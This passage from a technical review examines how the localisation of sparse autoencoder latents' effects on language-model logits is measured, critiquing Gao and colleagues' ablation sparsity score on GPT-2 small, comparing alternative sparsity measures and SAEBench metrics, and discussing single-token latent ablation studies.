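To see what is going on, suppose the changes at every position are equally spread over the vocabulary, with a score of s at each position taken alone, and let Aₜ be the sum of absolute changes at position t. The formula then splits into two factors:

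score = s × (sum of Aₜ)² / (T × sum of Aₜ²)

The second factor applies the same kind of score to the totals for the T positions instead of to individual logits. It is 1 if all positions change equally and 1/T if only one changes. The published score is the spread over tokens multiplied by the spread over positions, so a low value can come from either, and the score alone doesn't show which.

When s varies between positions, the split is no longer exact, but the overall score still can't exceed the spread over positions because s is at most 1.

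### The experiment on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues applied the score to TopK SAEs they had trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream after the layer 8 MLP, about three quarters of the way through the model. They used contexts of 64 tokens throughout the paper and recorded logits at 16 positions, so each effect vector had 50,257 × 16 = 804,112 entries. They varied both the total number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k.

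Ablating latents gave scores of 10–14%. For comparison, ablating single channels of the residual stream (individual coordinates of the 768-number vector) gave 60%, slightly below the theoretical value of 2/π, or about 64%, for random vectors.

A score of 10–14% means about 80,000 to 113,000 of the 804,112 entries, or 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per position if we divide evenly. That is far more than anyone can read through, and a latent that changed one logit at one position would score about 0.0001%. From these numbers alone, it's hard to agree with Gao and colleagues that the latents' effects are sparse "in an absolute sense". The relative result is much more convincing, because the latents score between a quarter and a sixth of what the channels do in the same model and with the same formula.

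The comparison with channels is incomplete because the paper doesn't report the score for random directions of the same length as the latents' contributions. A channel is one particular direction, chosen because it is a coordinate axis. The 2/π figure is calculated by assuming that the changes at all 16 positions come from the same Gaussian distribution. That assumption is worth checking against the 60% figure.

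### What 60% implies about positions

Ablating a channel should affect the ablated position more than the others, because the edit reaches the logits there directly through the residual stream but can reach later positions only through attention in the few remaining layers. The totals Aₜ should therefore be very uneven, which would lower the score to well below 64%.

A score of 60% leaves little room for this. The score can't exceed the spread over positions, so the changes must have covered at least 60% of the 16 positions, an effective number of 9.6. Even in this extreme case, where every logit at a given position moves by the same absolute amount, the total change at the ablated position could be at most about 5.3 times the average at the other 15. If the changes within each position were Gaussian, which is more realistic, the effective number of positions would be about 15, and the ablated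 position could have only about twice the effect of each later one. (These are calculations for a single ablation that scores exactly 60%, and they are not in the paper.)

There are several possible explanations. Attention may carry the effect of a missing channel forward much more strongly than expected. The 16 positions may not always have included the ablated one, since the paper describes them only as "future tokens (at the ablated index or later)". Or the implementation may differ from the description, for example by ablating the channel at more than one position.

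First tokens could contribute too. Gao and colleagues found that, at most layers of GPT-2 small, the norm of the residual stream is more than ten times as large at the first position of a text as elsewhere. They link this to earlier findings that attention at later positions defaults to the first token. Ablating a channel there might well disturb every later prediction. But each context has only one first position, so this would matter much only if first tokens made up a large share of the sampled token indices, and they don't state how they drew that sample.

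The released code doesn't resolve the question. OpenAI's README for the GPT-2 small SAEs points to a visualizer and to files for the architecture, the training procedure and the list of available SAEs, but not to any file for computing ablation sparsity.

### What a latent that scores 12% might look like

The same arithmetic makes the 10–14% for latents ambiguous. If the latents' effects were as even across positions as the channels' effects seem to have been, almost all of the localisation would be over tokens, with an effective 11–15% of the vocabulary changing at each position. If their effects were instead unstructured over tokens, with Gaussian changes everywhere, a score of 10–14% would require the effects to be concentrated on an effective 2.5 to 3.5 of the 16 positions. That would happen if the ablated position changed about 16 to 25 times as much as each later one.

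In that second scenario, latents would affect the following text less than channels do but would be no more selective about words. The published numbers don't rule this out, although Gao and colleagues' examples make it unlikely as a complete explanation. They report that ablating a latent typically had effects one could predict from the text that activated it, such as the closing quotation marks. Unstructured changes to the whole vocabulary would not be predictable in this way.

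Here are four invented patterns that all produce about the same score:

| Pattern | Score |
|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens move equally at each of the 16 positions, and no others move | 11.9% |
| Every token moves, with Gaussian changes, at three positions, and nothing moves at the other 13 | 11.9% |
| At every position, ten tokens move by 5 logits and all the rest by 0.025 | 12.1% |
| 81% of latents move only ten tokens at one position, and 19% move everything everywhere with Gaussian changes (average over latents) | 12.1% |

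The third pattern would be strong evidence for the hypothesis of sparse effects. Each latent would strongly promote or suppress a short list of tokens, and its effects on other tokens would be the weak interference that superposition makes unavoidable. The second pattern would nearly refute the hypothesis. In the fourth, most latents are extremely localised, and a minority with broad effects accounts for nearly all of the average.

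The fourth pattern is possible because an ordinary average uses a linear scale. Changes to 10 entries and to 1,000 out of 804,112 both round to 0%, so differences among narrow latents hardly affect the average, while a single dense latent raises it a lot. A median over latents, or a histogram on a logarithmic scale, would show whether this is happening. The paper gives 10–14% without saying whether the range covers different SAEs or different latents. Its figure plots the score against n and k, so the range probably covers different SAEs.

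Gao and colleagues also estimated how many vocabulary entries each latent in the same SAEs is active on. They used a different formula, based on entropy, which also gives m when a latent is equally active on m tokens. About a quarter of the latents formed a cluster that were each active on fewer than 100 tokens by this measure, while the rest were sometimes active on as many as 1,000. These numbers aren't strictly comparable with ablation sparsity, but they are well below 5,000. If both measures are taken at face value, the latents are active on fewer tokens than they affect. Some of that difference may again be faint background, since TopK sets weak activations to exactly zero but weak changes in the logits still count.

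### More latents and more active latents

Increasing the total number of latents generally improved ablation sparsity and the paper's other quality measures. This is consistent with larger SAEs splitting broad latents into more specific ones.

The number of active latents, k, had a less obvious effect. Up to a point, SAEs with larger k had latents with more localised effects, so forcing the activations to be sparser made the effects less sparse. Olah and colleagues suggested that features should be sparse both as representations and as actions. Within this range of k, the two kinds of sparsity traded off against each other, though one might have guessed that improving one would help the other.

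Gao and colleagues saw a similar conflict between narrow effects and easily explained activations. To test how easily activations could be explained, they used Neuron to Graph (N2G), an automated method that describes a latent by short patterns of tokens with wildcards. N2G takes texts that activate the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, and then replaces tokens with padding to see which ones matter. A larger dictionary size n made effects narrower and activations easier to explain, while a larger k also made effects narrower but made activations harder to explain.

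| Change to the SAE | Token-pattern explanations | Ablation sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| More total latents (n) | better | better |
| More active latents (k), below 512 | worse | better |
| k = 512 | unusually easy when n = 2,048 | worse |

The paper doesn't explain why a larger k gives narrower effects. One guess is that an SAE with only 32 active latents per token has to use each latent for several things that usually occur together, so each latent has the combined effects of all of them. With 128, the SAE can represent those things separately, and each one affects fewer tokens. Another possibility is that a larger k adds latents whose effects stay closer to the ablated position, which would also lower the score.

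A third possible explanation is that the averages include different numbers of latents. Each token has 32 active latents in one SAE and 256 in the other, and the additional ones have weaker activations. If weakly active latents tend to have narrower effects, the average would be lower in the second SAE even if the strongest latents in both had equally broad effects. Scoring only the 32 most active latents in each SAE would test this.

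The trend reversed at k = 512, which is two thirds of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. With k that large, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding sparse features. It can learn the directions along which the activations vary most, as principal component analysis does, and use most of them on most tokens. The latents are then little more than a new set of coordinates. Gao and colleagues checked for such solutions by measuring how often the 768 most frequently active latents were active. They found many dense latents in some of their SAEs, starting at around k = 256 and especially at k = 512.

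In a TopK SAE, each token activates k of the n latents, so the average latent is active on k/n of all tokens. This average density is about one token in a thousand when n = 32,768 and k = 32, but one in four when n = 2,048 and k = 512.

The curve of reconstruction error against k also bent at this point, and increasing n reduced the error much less than before. The latents seemed noticeably less interpretable to Gao and colleagues, although they describe this as anecdotal.

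The reversal is probably the best evidence that ablation sparsity measures something useful. The dense SAEs are bad for interpretability, and their scores got worse even though the metric doesn't use how often each latent is active. N2G gave the opposite result for the SAE with n = 2,048 and k = 512. Its latents were easy to describe on average, because a latent that is active nearly everywhere has a trivial token pattern. Measuring effects as well as activations therefore revealed a failure that token patterns alone would have missed.

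However, the evidence comes from one sweep on one small model, and the paper reports the direction of the trends without error bars. The 10–14% range is also narrow compared with its distance from 60%. If that range covers the SAEs in the sweep, changing n and k matters far less than using an SAE at all.

### Later layers look more localised

Gao and colleagues also compared SAEs trained at different layers of GPT-2 small, all with 32,768 latents and k = 32. Token patterns explained the activations of earlier-layer latents better, and later-layer latents had more localised effects on the logits.

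Later latents may well have more specific jobs, such as promoting a particular word, but the score would fall in later layers even if they didn't. An ablation can affect other positions only through attention, and each later layer has fewer attention blocks above it. After the final layer there are none, so an ablation there changes the logits only at its own position. With 16 positions, the score can't exceed 1/16, or 6.25%, and a random direction with Gaussian effects would score 4%, well below the 10–14% that Gao and colleagues report for latents at layer 8.

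Separating the two explanations requires the score for channels or random directions at every layer, and the 60% baseline is for layer 8 only. If their scores fall as quickly as the latents' do, the trend comes from the architecture and is little evidence about the latents. Computing the score with T = 1, at the ablated position alone, would also help, because the number of remaining attention blocks would then matter much less.

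Gao and colleagues' choice of layer gives another reason to be cautious about preferring the layer with the lowest score. In early experiments, they found that SAEs trained on the last layer of GPT-2 small were qualitatively worse than those trained on layer 8, so they used layer 8 in later ones. They also wanted a layer near the end of the model that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. In a layer that is specialised for this, latents might have neat effects on the logits, but we might learn less from them about how the model arrived at those logits.

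### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

There seems to be no published replication of the score on another model. The June 2024 preprint by Gao and colleagues and the ICLR 2025 version give the same definition and numbers, all for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on GPT-4 but did not publish ablation sparsity for them. A footnote states that each result in the paper either looked qualitatively similar on both models or came from only one of them, but it does not specify which applies to ablation sparsity.

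Later work has mostly measured other things. Noël audited five papers that ablate single latents, and only Gao and colleagues' paper measured the sparsity of the effect vector. Cho and colleagues ran single-latent ablations under eight conditions, with 208 layer-level tests. This covers much more than one layer of GPT-2 small, but they tested whether ablation lowered the logit of the one token that each latent should affect.

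A replication might take little additional compute. An ordinary forward pass already produces logits for the whole vocabulary, and studies that look at one target token discard nearly all of them. Computing L1 and L2 from the full list, separately at each position, would be enough to calculate Gao and colleagues' score and to see how much of it comes from positions.

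## Other scores for how far an effect spreads

There are many other ways to reduce an effect vector to one number, and they can disagree completely about the same ablation. The previous section's invented example makes a good test. At one position, it moves ten of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens by 5 logits and the other 50,247 by 0.05, about half of them up and half down. Ablation sparsity gives 35%, or about 17,500 tokens. Other formulas give anything from ten tokens to the whole vocabulary:

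| Score | The example | One token moves by 1 | Every token moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that move by more than 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 50,257 |
| Tokens that move by more than 0.01 | 50,257 | 1 | 50,257 |
| Top ten tokens' share of the absolute change | 2% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Top ten tokens' share of the squared change | 67% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Effective number, (L1/L2)² | 17,480 | 1 | 50,257 |
| Effective number, entropy of absolute changes | 46,800 | 1 | 50,257 |
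| Effective number, entropy of squared changes | 327 | 1 | 50,257 |
| Effective number, fourth powers | 23 | 1 | 50,257 |
| Hoyer's measure (1 = most localised) | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Gini index (1 = most localised) | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

### Counts

The simplest score is the number of tokens i with |Δᵢ| > ε, where Δᵢ is the logit change and ε is a threshold. A low score means the effect is on few enough tokens for a person to list, but the choice of ε can change the result, as the top two rows show. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a survey of fifteen formulas from signal processing, Hurley and Rickard (2008) call this dependence on ε undesirable. They think counting every non-zero entry is even worse, because an infinitesimal value then counts as much as a large one.

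One can set the threshold relative to the largest change, such as at a tenth of it. The count no longer depends on the latent's strength, and is ten in the example. But one extreme change can raise the threshold above all the others. If one of the ten tokens moved by 60 logits instead of 5, the threshold would be 6 and the count would fall to one.

One can also count the tokens whose probability changes by more than some amount τ. This count has a ceiling because the absolute changes in probability can't add up to more than 2. With τ = 0.01, the count is always below 200, whatever the latent does to the other 50,000 tokens.

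Another count is the number of positions where the most likely next token changes:

flips = number of positions t where argmax p(t) ≠ argmax q(t)

with p and q the predictions before and after the ablation. This is easy to interpret, because a model that always outputs its top token would write something different at exactly those positions. But it depends heavily on how close the top two tokens were. If they had probabilities of 30% and 29%, their logits differed by only 0.03, and the faint background in the example could swap them. If they had 99% and 0.5%, the gap was 5.3 logits, and even a fall of 5 would leave the order unchanged. The count also says nothing about how many tokens moved at each position, so it measures consequences more than localisation.

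### Shares and effective numbers

If someone plans to describe a latent by its top ten tokens, it is natural to ask how much of the effect those tokens account for:

share of top m = (sum of the m largest |Δᵢ|) / (sum of all |Δᵢ|)

In the example, the top ten tokens account for 2% of the total change, or 67% if the changes are squared first. Squaring better fits Hurley and Rickard's informal definition of sparsity, in which a few coefficients hold most of the "energy". Even with squares, the result depends on the cutoff, because eight tokens account for half of the squared change but it takes 35,232 to account for 90%.

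Entropy avoids the choice of m. Let aᵢ be token i's share of the total absolute change. Then

effective number = exp(−sum of aᵢ log aᵢ)

This equals m when m tokens move equally, just as (L1/L2)² does, but it gives more weight to small changes. In the example it is 46,800 tokens, or 93% of the vocabulary. Using shares of the squared change instead gives 327. Applying the (L1/L2)² formula to the squared changes gives (sum of Δᵢ²)² / (sum of Δᵢ⁴), which is 23.

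A higher power gives less weight to the background of small changes. The mathematics doesn't determine which power is right. Someone looking for side effects might want a low power, since 50,000 small changes could matter together, while someone labelling latents would want a high one.

(Hurley and Rickard mark their entropy measure as failing even the requirement that rescaling a vector should leave its sparsity unchanged. The formula they print divides by the total energy, so it can't depend on scale, and that verdict shouldn't count against entropy here.)

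### The Gini index and Hoyer's measure

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth, and it applies equally well to inequality of logit changes. Sort the absolute changes from smallest, c₁, to largest, cₙ:

Gini = 1 − 2 × sum over k of (cₖ / L1) × (n − k + ½) / n

Hurley and Rickard recommend it because it was the only one of their fifteen measures to meet all six of their criteria. By these criteria, sparsity should:

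- fall when a large entry gives some of its value to a smaller one (Robin Hood)
- stay the same when every entry is multiplied by a constant (Scaling)
- fall when every entry increases by the same amount (Rising Tide)
- stay the same when the vector is joined to a copy of itself (Cloning)
- rise when one entry becomes enormous (Bill Gates)
- rise when zeros are added (Babies).

Ablation sparsity was not among the fifteen, but it also meets all six criteria if we read a lower score as sparser. As the previous section showed, it depends only on the ratio of the absolute changes' standard deviation to their mean, and falls as that ratio rises. Joining the vector to a copy of itself changes neither the standard deviation nor the mean, adding a constant raises only the mean, and a Robin Hood transfer lowers only the standard deviation. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio, and Hurley and Rickard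 prove that the remaining two criteria follow from the others. The criteria therefore give no reason to prefer Gini to ablation sparsity for effect vectors, though the two scores differ greatly on the example.

The Gini score of 0.02 is also hard to defend, because it means that the changes are almost perfectly equal. The score is so low because the ten large changes make up so little of the total, and partly because every change in the artificial background has the same size. With a Gaussian background of the same average size, the score rises to 0.43, but that background already scores 0.41 without the ten large changes, so they barely affect the result. This is by design, since Hurley and Rickard wanted large coefficients to have less weight so that they would not overwhelm small ones. For logit changes, the opposite is usually preferable, because the small ones may be mostly interference.

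Hoyer's measure does better in this test, giving 0.46 with the ten large changes and 0.20 without them. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defined it as

Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

which is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all have the same size. For long vectors this is almost exactly 1 minus the square root of ablation sparsity. An ablation sparsity of 10% becomes 0.68, 14% becomes 0.63 and the 60% for residual stream channels becomes 0.23. For vectors of the same length the two scores always give the same ranking, so Hoyer's measure can't serve as independent confirmation of Gao and colleagues' result.

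It fails only the Cloning criterion, and *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) calls this failure mild in high dimensions. Joining the example vector to a copy of itself lowers the score by only 0.0005. However, the formula in that paper uses the absolute value of the sum instead of the sum of absolute values, which works there because the entries are assumed to share a sign. Logit changes can be positive or negative, so the background changes would cancel out, and the example would score 0.99 under that formula if all ten large changes were increases. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure because it ignores scale, but describes it as "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity".

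### Kurtosis without an ablation

One can also skip the ablation and look only at the weights. The direct logit weight of latent j on token i is the dot product wᵢ = uᵢ · dⱼ, where uᵢ is the token's unembedding vector and dⱼ the latent's decoder direction. A single matrix multiplication gives these weights for every latent in the SAE. Their kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are:

kurtosis = mean of (wᵢ − w̄)⁴ / (mean of (wᵢ − w̄)²)²

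Gaussian weights have a kurtosis of 3. Weights in the same proportions as the example's logit changes would have a kurtosis of about 2,200, so the effect is very clearly narrow by this measure.

Kurtosis raises each weight's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so one token can produce most of the score. Adding one weight 30 standard deviations from the mean to 50,256 Gaussian weights raises kurtosis from 3 to about 18, while ablation sparsity computed from the same weights falls only from 64% to 63%. Hurley and Rickard also drew vectors of zeros and ones, gradually increasing the proportion of zeros, and found that kurtosis barely rose until the vectors were already very sparse. It is therefore a poor guide to differences among moderately broad latents.

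The larger limitation is that direct weights leave out everything the later layers do, including any effect on later positions. Copying latents, for example, may have no unusually large direct weights. Low kurtosis therefore isn't evidence of a broad effect, although high kurtosis is decent evidence that a latent directly promotes or suppresses particular tokens.

### Large logit changes that alter no prediction

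All the scores based on logit changes give a token's change the same weight however unlikely the token is. Suppose that, before the example ablation, two tokens shared nearly all the probability equally, and each of the ten strongly affected tokens had a probability of one in a million. Raising those ten by 5 logits gives each a probability of about 0.015%, or 0.15% in total. If the faint background raises one of the two likely tokens by 0.05 logits and lowers the other by 0.05, their probabilities each change by about 2.5 percentage points. Applying (L1/L2)² to the probability changes therefore gives an effective number of about two, which mainly reflects the two likely tokens rather than the ten strongly affected ones.

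In a context where the ten tokens each had a probability of 5%, the same logit changes would raise their total probability from 50% to over 99%. Unlike a logit score, which describes what the latent could do across many contexts, a probability score describes its effect in a single context. As an earlier section explained, probability changes also look narrow whenever the original prediction was narrow, so weighting by probability replaces one distortion with another. It would be best to report both scores, with the probability score computed on text where the latent is normally active.

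### Comparing a target with its alternatives

When a researcher already knows which token a latent should affect, the obvious test is whether that token moves relative to its competitors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this for spelling. Their prompts give the first letters of a few words and end with a word whose first letter the model must supply. With g for the logits at the end of the prompt, y for the correct letter and L for the 26 capital letters, their metric is

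m = g[y] − (1/25) × sum of g[l] over the other letters l in L

A latent's effect is the change in m when the latent is ablated at the word's own token. Any constant added to all the logits cancels out.

Using this metric, Chanin and colleagues found a misleading latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 appears to detect words beginning with S, but it is not active on "short". On that word, ablating latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various forms, had a far larger effect on m than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed latent 1085's component along the direction of a linear classifier for "starts with S" before ablating the latent. They call this feature absorption. A specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active, so a list of the texts that activate the general latent gives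 a false picture of its role.

But m does not measure localisation. It falls by 1 if the correct letter's logit falls by 1, if all 25 others rise by 1, or if a single wrong letter's logit rises by 25. It excludes every token that is not a capital letter, so an ablation could disrupt the rest of the vocabulary without changing m. The metric also stops working in later layers, because an ablation at the word itself has no effect once attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. For this reason, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, replaced ablation in its version of the absorption test.

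### Immediate and delayed effects

An effect can also spread over time. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compare a latent's influence on the next token with its influence on later ones. If an edit at position i changes the prediction of token j by a KL divergence of dⱼ, then

Q = (sum of dⱼ over all j > i + 1) / dᵢ₊₁

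Rofin and colleagues mainly want to know why a model trained to predict the next token learns features that don't help with that prediction. One reason is that later positions can read those features through attention, so part of the training gradient comes from later predictions. They show that Q approximates the ratio of that part to the part from the immediate prediction. The approximation holds only close to the finished model, and it doesn't establish how the feature originally arose.

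They computed Q for latents in Gemma 2 2B by ablating them where they were active. Latents with very high or very low Q were often related to code or the formal structure of text. In a log-normal fit, the standard deviation of log Q was 1.63 for these formal latents (a factor of about 5 in Q) and 1.23 for the rest (a factor of about 3.4). Steering with high-Q latents made the model write more code and punctuation than average, but steering with low-Q latents did not, so the link to formal text is better supported for high Q.

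Q describes timing and gives no information about the number of tokens affected at each position. It also depends on how far ahead one looks. If the KL divergence is 0.01 for the next token and 0.001 for each of the following 50, Q is 5, although the immediate effect is ten times any later one. If one stops after 15 later tokens, Q is 1.5. A latent with almost no immediate effect can have an enormous Q just because the denominator is tiny. (The ablation itself is slightly ambiguous. The paper describes it as setting the latent to zero, but also as removing the residual stream's whole component along the latent's direction. These differ whenever other latents contribute along that direction.)

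### Changing one concept and sparing others

Most people who want narrow effects care less about how many tokens change in probability than about whether they can change one thing without changing another. For example, an edit that makes a model treat Paris as a Japanese city should change the probabilities of many tokens, including "Japan", "Japanese" and perhaps "yen", but it should not change what the model predicts about unrelated facts.

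SAEBench tests how far an effect spreads at the level of concepts. Its eight metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, feature absorption, unlearning, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They do not include ablation sparsity, which Karvonen and colleagues mention only in an appendix on related work, when describing Gao and colleagues' evaluations.

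RAVEL uses entities with several known attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and lets the model complete sentences about Paris. The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score how well the other attributes survive. The final disentanglement score is their average. (The appendix to Chanin's audit, described below, swaps the names of the isolation and disentanglement scores, but its numbers fit this definition.)

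RAVEL is SAEBench's closest test of localised effects on the model's output, but it edits a group of latents instead of ablating one. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects the group to do well on both cause and isolation. A good score therefore shows that some combination of latents can make a clean edit, but each latent alone might still have broad effects. The test also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, because adding it back lowered the scores.

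TPP takes groups of classes such as professions and trains a linear classifier (a probe) for each. It then ablates the latents most relevant to one class and checks whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the others do:

TPP = (average accuracy lost by the targeted probe) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes)

If ablating the latents for "attorney" lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 25 points and the others' by 2, the contribution is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. (The formula in the paper subtracts in the other direction, which would make good isolation negative.) The calculation doesn't run the rest of the language model, so TPP measures whether the SAE stores concepts in separate latents. A latent could get a perfect score while changing every logit.

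Both scores tended to be higher for SAEs with more active latents, and were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent. The result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that, up to a point, a larger k made effects more localised, although the two studies measured quite different things.

### How reliable are these benchmarks?

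David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran three main checks and recommends against using TPP or SCR at all.

He first scored the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. With ten latents ablated, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 39% of the mean, so most small differences between SAEs would be noise. RAVEL's disentanglement score averaged 0.706 and varied by 0.2%, while its cause score varied by 2.8%.

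He then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could check directly how well each SAE recovered the true directions. At ten latents, TPP's rank correlation with recovery quality was −0.03. It rose to 0.60 at 500 latents, but was even higher (0.71) when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn.

Finally, he scored SAEs repeatedly during training and found that TPP with 50 or more latents fell as training went on in every SAE he tested, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found, oddly, that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real one. They cautioned that the probes' accuracies were too different for a fair comparison, but the audit makes TPP harder to trust even for comparing SAEs trained on the same model.

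RAVEL does better. Its disentanglement score is repeatable, but we don't know whether it tracks how well an SAE has recovered the model's features. This is a large gap, and the synthetic test can't fill it because RAVEL needs a real language model and facts about real entities.

Another of Chanin's controls supports measuring effects in general. He shuffled the SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent was active on the same text but wrote the wrong vector. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores barely changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004. The audit doesn't cover ablation sparsity, but the same controls would be straightforward to run on it. The shuffled decoder would be particularly informative, because if shuffled latents also scored 10–14%, the score would reflect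 the set of decoder directions and not the match between a latent's activations and its effects.

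## Which latents have narrow effects and which have broad ones

Gao and colleagues' 10–14% is an average, so we can't tell from it which kinds of latent have narrow effects. Three studies from 2026 come closer to an answer, because each ablates latents of a known kind. The first ablates latents for a single word, the second ablates latents whose decoder direction points to a group of related words, and the third ablates latents involved in recalling facts or copying from the prompt. However, none reports a localisation score. The first two mainly measured how strongly a latent affects one chosen token, and the third measured whether a latent has the same effect in different contexts.

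### Latents for a single token

A latent for just one word, such as "Manhattan", seems likely to have a narrow effect. Cho and colleagues searched for such latents among 3.9 million across six models. Their SAEs come from three families: Google's GemmaScope, LlamaScope for Llama models, and BatchTopK SAEs trained by other researchers. They group an older set of SAEs for GPT-2 small with GemmaScope.

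To choose latents for the ablations, they compared each latent's decoder direction with every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when the model reads it. A latent qualified if its highest cosine similarity with any token, c₁, was above 0.2 and the relative gap between c₁ and the second-highest similarity c₂, (c₁ − c₂)/c₁, was in the top 1% for that layer.

This rule can select at most 1% of a layer's latents, so any SAEs in which most of the top 1% pass the similarity test will give about the same figure. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the rule selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of latents in six of the eight SAEs with 16,384 latents. Cho and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the activation function hardly matters there, but the agreement is weak evidence of how common single-token latents are.

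Noël tried to reproduce the detector at that layer and found only 0.41–0.44 times the reported prevalence, using what appeared to be four times as much text. He could not explain the discrepancy, and he does not dispute the ablation results. The original paper counts 158 latents at this layer in its comparison of SAE architectures and 129 in its ablation results. If Noël was comparing against 158, he found about 65–70, which is about half of even the smaller count. Which latents count as single-token evidently depends on details of the procedure that the paper does not specify.

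Cho and colleagues ablated each latent at the positions where it was active in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, and averaged the change in the matching token's logit for the next position. When a latent for "Manhattan" is active on "Manhattan", the test therefore measures whether ablating it makes a second "Manhattan" less likely to follow, which is rarely the prediction that matters.

The main control was to ablate other latents from the same SAE, with average activations within a factor of two of the single-token latent's, and record the same token's logit. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers, after a correction for the number of tests. Of the other 30 layers, 24 were in the two sets of SAEs for the small model Gemma-3-1B. The difference also held among the quarter of latents with the weakest activations, so strong activations don't explain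 it.

This is an easy test to pass, because there is little reason to expect an unrelated latent to affect "Manhattan". The median change for controls was 0.0012 logits or less in every set of SAEs. In five of the seven sets, the median drop for single-token latents was below 0.006 logits, which lowers the token's odds by about half a percent. Llama-3.1-8B had a much larger median drop of 0.37 logits, which lowers the odds by about 31%.

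The second control addresses a problem with the selection rule. Gemma models use the same vectors to embed input tokens and to compute output logits (tied embeddings). Removing a latent whose vector points towards the embedding of "Manhattan" should therefore lower the logit of "Manhattan", whatever the latent's role. To check whether this explained the result, Cho and colleagues looked for other latents equally well aligned with the token's embedding.

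A typical single-token latent in Gemma-2-2B had between zero and two closely matched counterparts, and the Llama latents had none, so most comparisons used the nearest available latents. These were a poor match, with a median difference in cosine similarity of 0.18 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama.

The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, their average drop was 0.475, against 0.035 for the controls. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.91, against 1.32 for the controls, which had more than two thirds of the effect despite being badly matched. In the better-matched comparison, which used 315 controls from five Gemma-2-2B layers, the single-token latents also had larger effects, although their median drop was only 0.003. Alignment probably accounts for only part of the effect.

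These results only show how strongly the latents affect one token, so we can't tell whether "Manhattan" latents have narrow effects. Cho and colleagues also measured this effect using that token's raw logit, so even a constant shift in all the logits would count as an effect.

The strength of a latent's effect also depends on the SAE. A latent for the token "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 lowered that token's logit by 0.38 in a GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 in a BatchTopK SAE for the same model. In TopK SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average drop shrank steadily from 0.152 to 0.036 as k, the number of active latents per token, rose from 25 to 100, perhaps because a larger k divides the same effect among more latents. Gao and colleagues found that a larger k made effects more localised, up to a point. If a larger k also weakens effects, comparisons of localisation across values of k should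 report strength too.

### Early and late layers

In Gemma models, ablating a single-token latent usually changes the final logit more when the latent is in a later layer. For GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop rises from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last. Cho and colleagues also measured disruption inside the model with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. By this measure, ablations in early layers caused 4–16 times as much total disruption downstream as ablations in late layers. They conclude that disruption from ablating early latents spreads through later layers, while late latents act directly on the output.

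That account is plausible, since a late latent has few layers left to act through. But ablating an early latent also leaves more later layers to disrupt. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many layers after it as a layer in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over later layers, as the description suggests, the number of layers alone could explain most of the difference. Only one of the four sets of SAEs has a ratio, 16, that is clearly higher than we would expect from the number of layers. Averaging the disruption over the later layers would be a better test.

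In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and had fallen to 0.11 by layer 30. This differs from the Gemma trend in strength, so depth alone doesn't determine how strongly a latent affects its own token.

There is better evidence that early effects spread further along the text. Noël measured the KL divergence three tokens after an ablation as a fraction of the divergence at the ablated position, for 300 Gemma-2-2B latents at each of four layers:

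| Layer | Transformer blocks remaining | KL three tokens later, relative to the ablated position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 |

The decline is large but doesn't follow the number of remaining blocks in any simple way. A power law that Noël fitted to the two middle layers predicted 0.760 at layer 5 and 0.003 at layer 24. These ratios measure spread over positions, so an early latent could still affect only a few tokens at each position.

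### Latents that point to related tokens

Liu and Deng chose latents by their likely effect on the output. They scored each token by the direct logit weight introduced earlier, computed from a normalised decoder direction. A latent passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and a few tokens dominated the top hundred scores. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B passed with tokens such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold".

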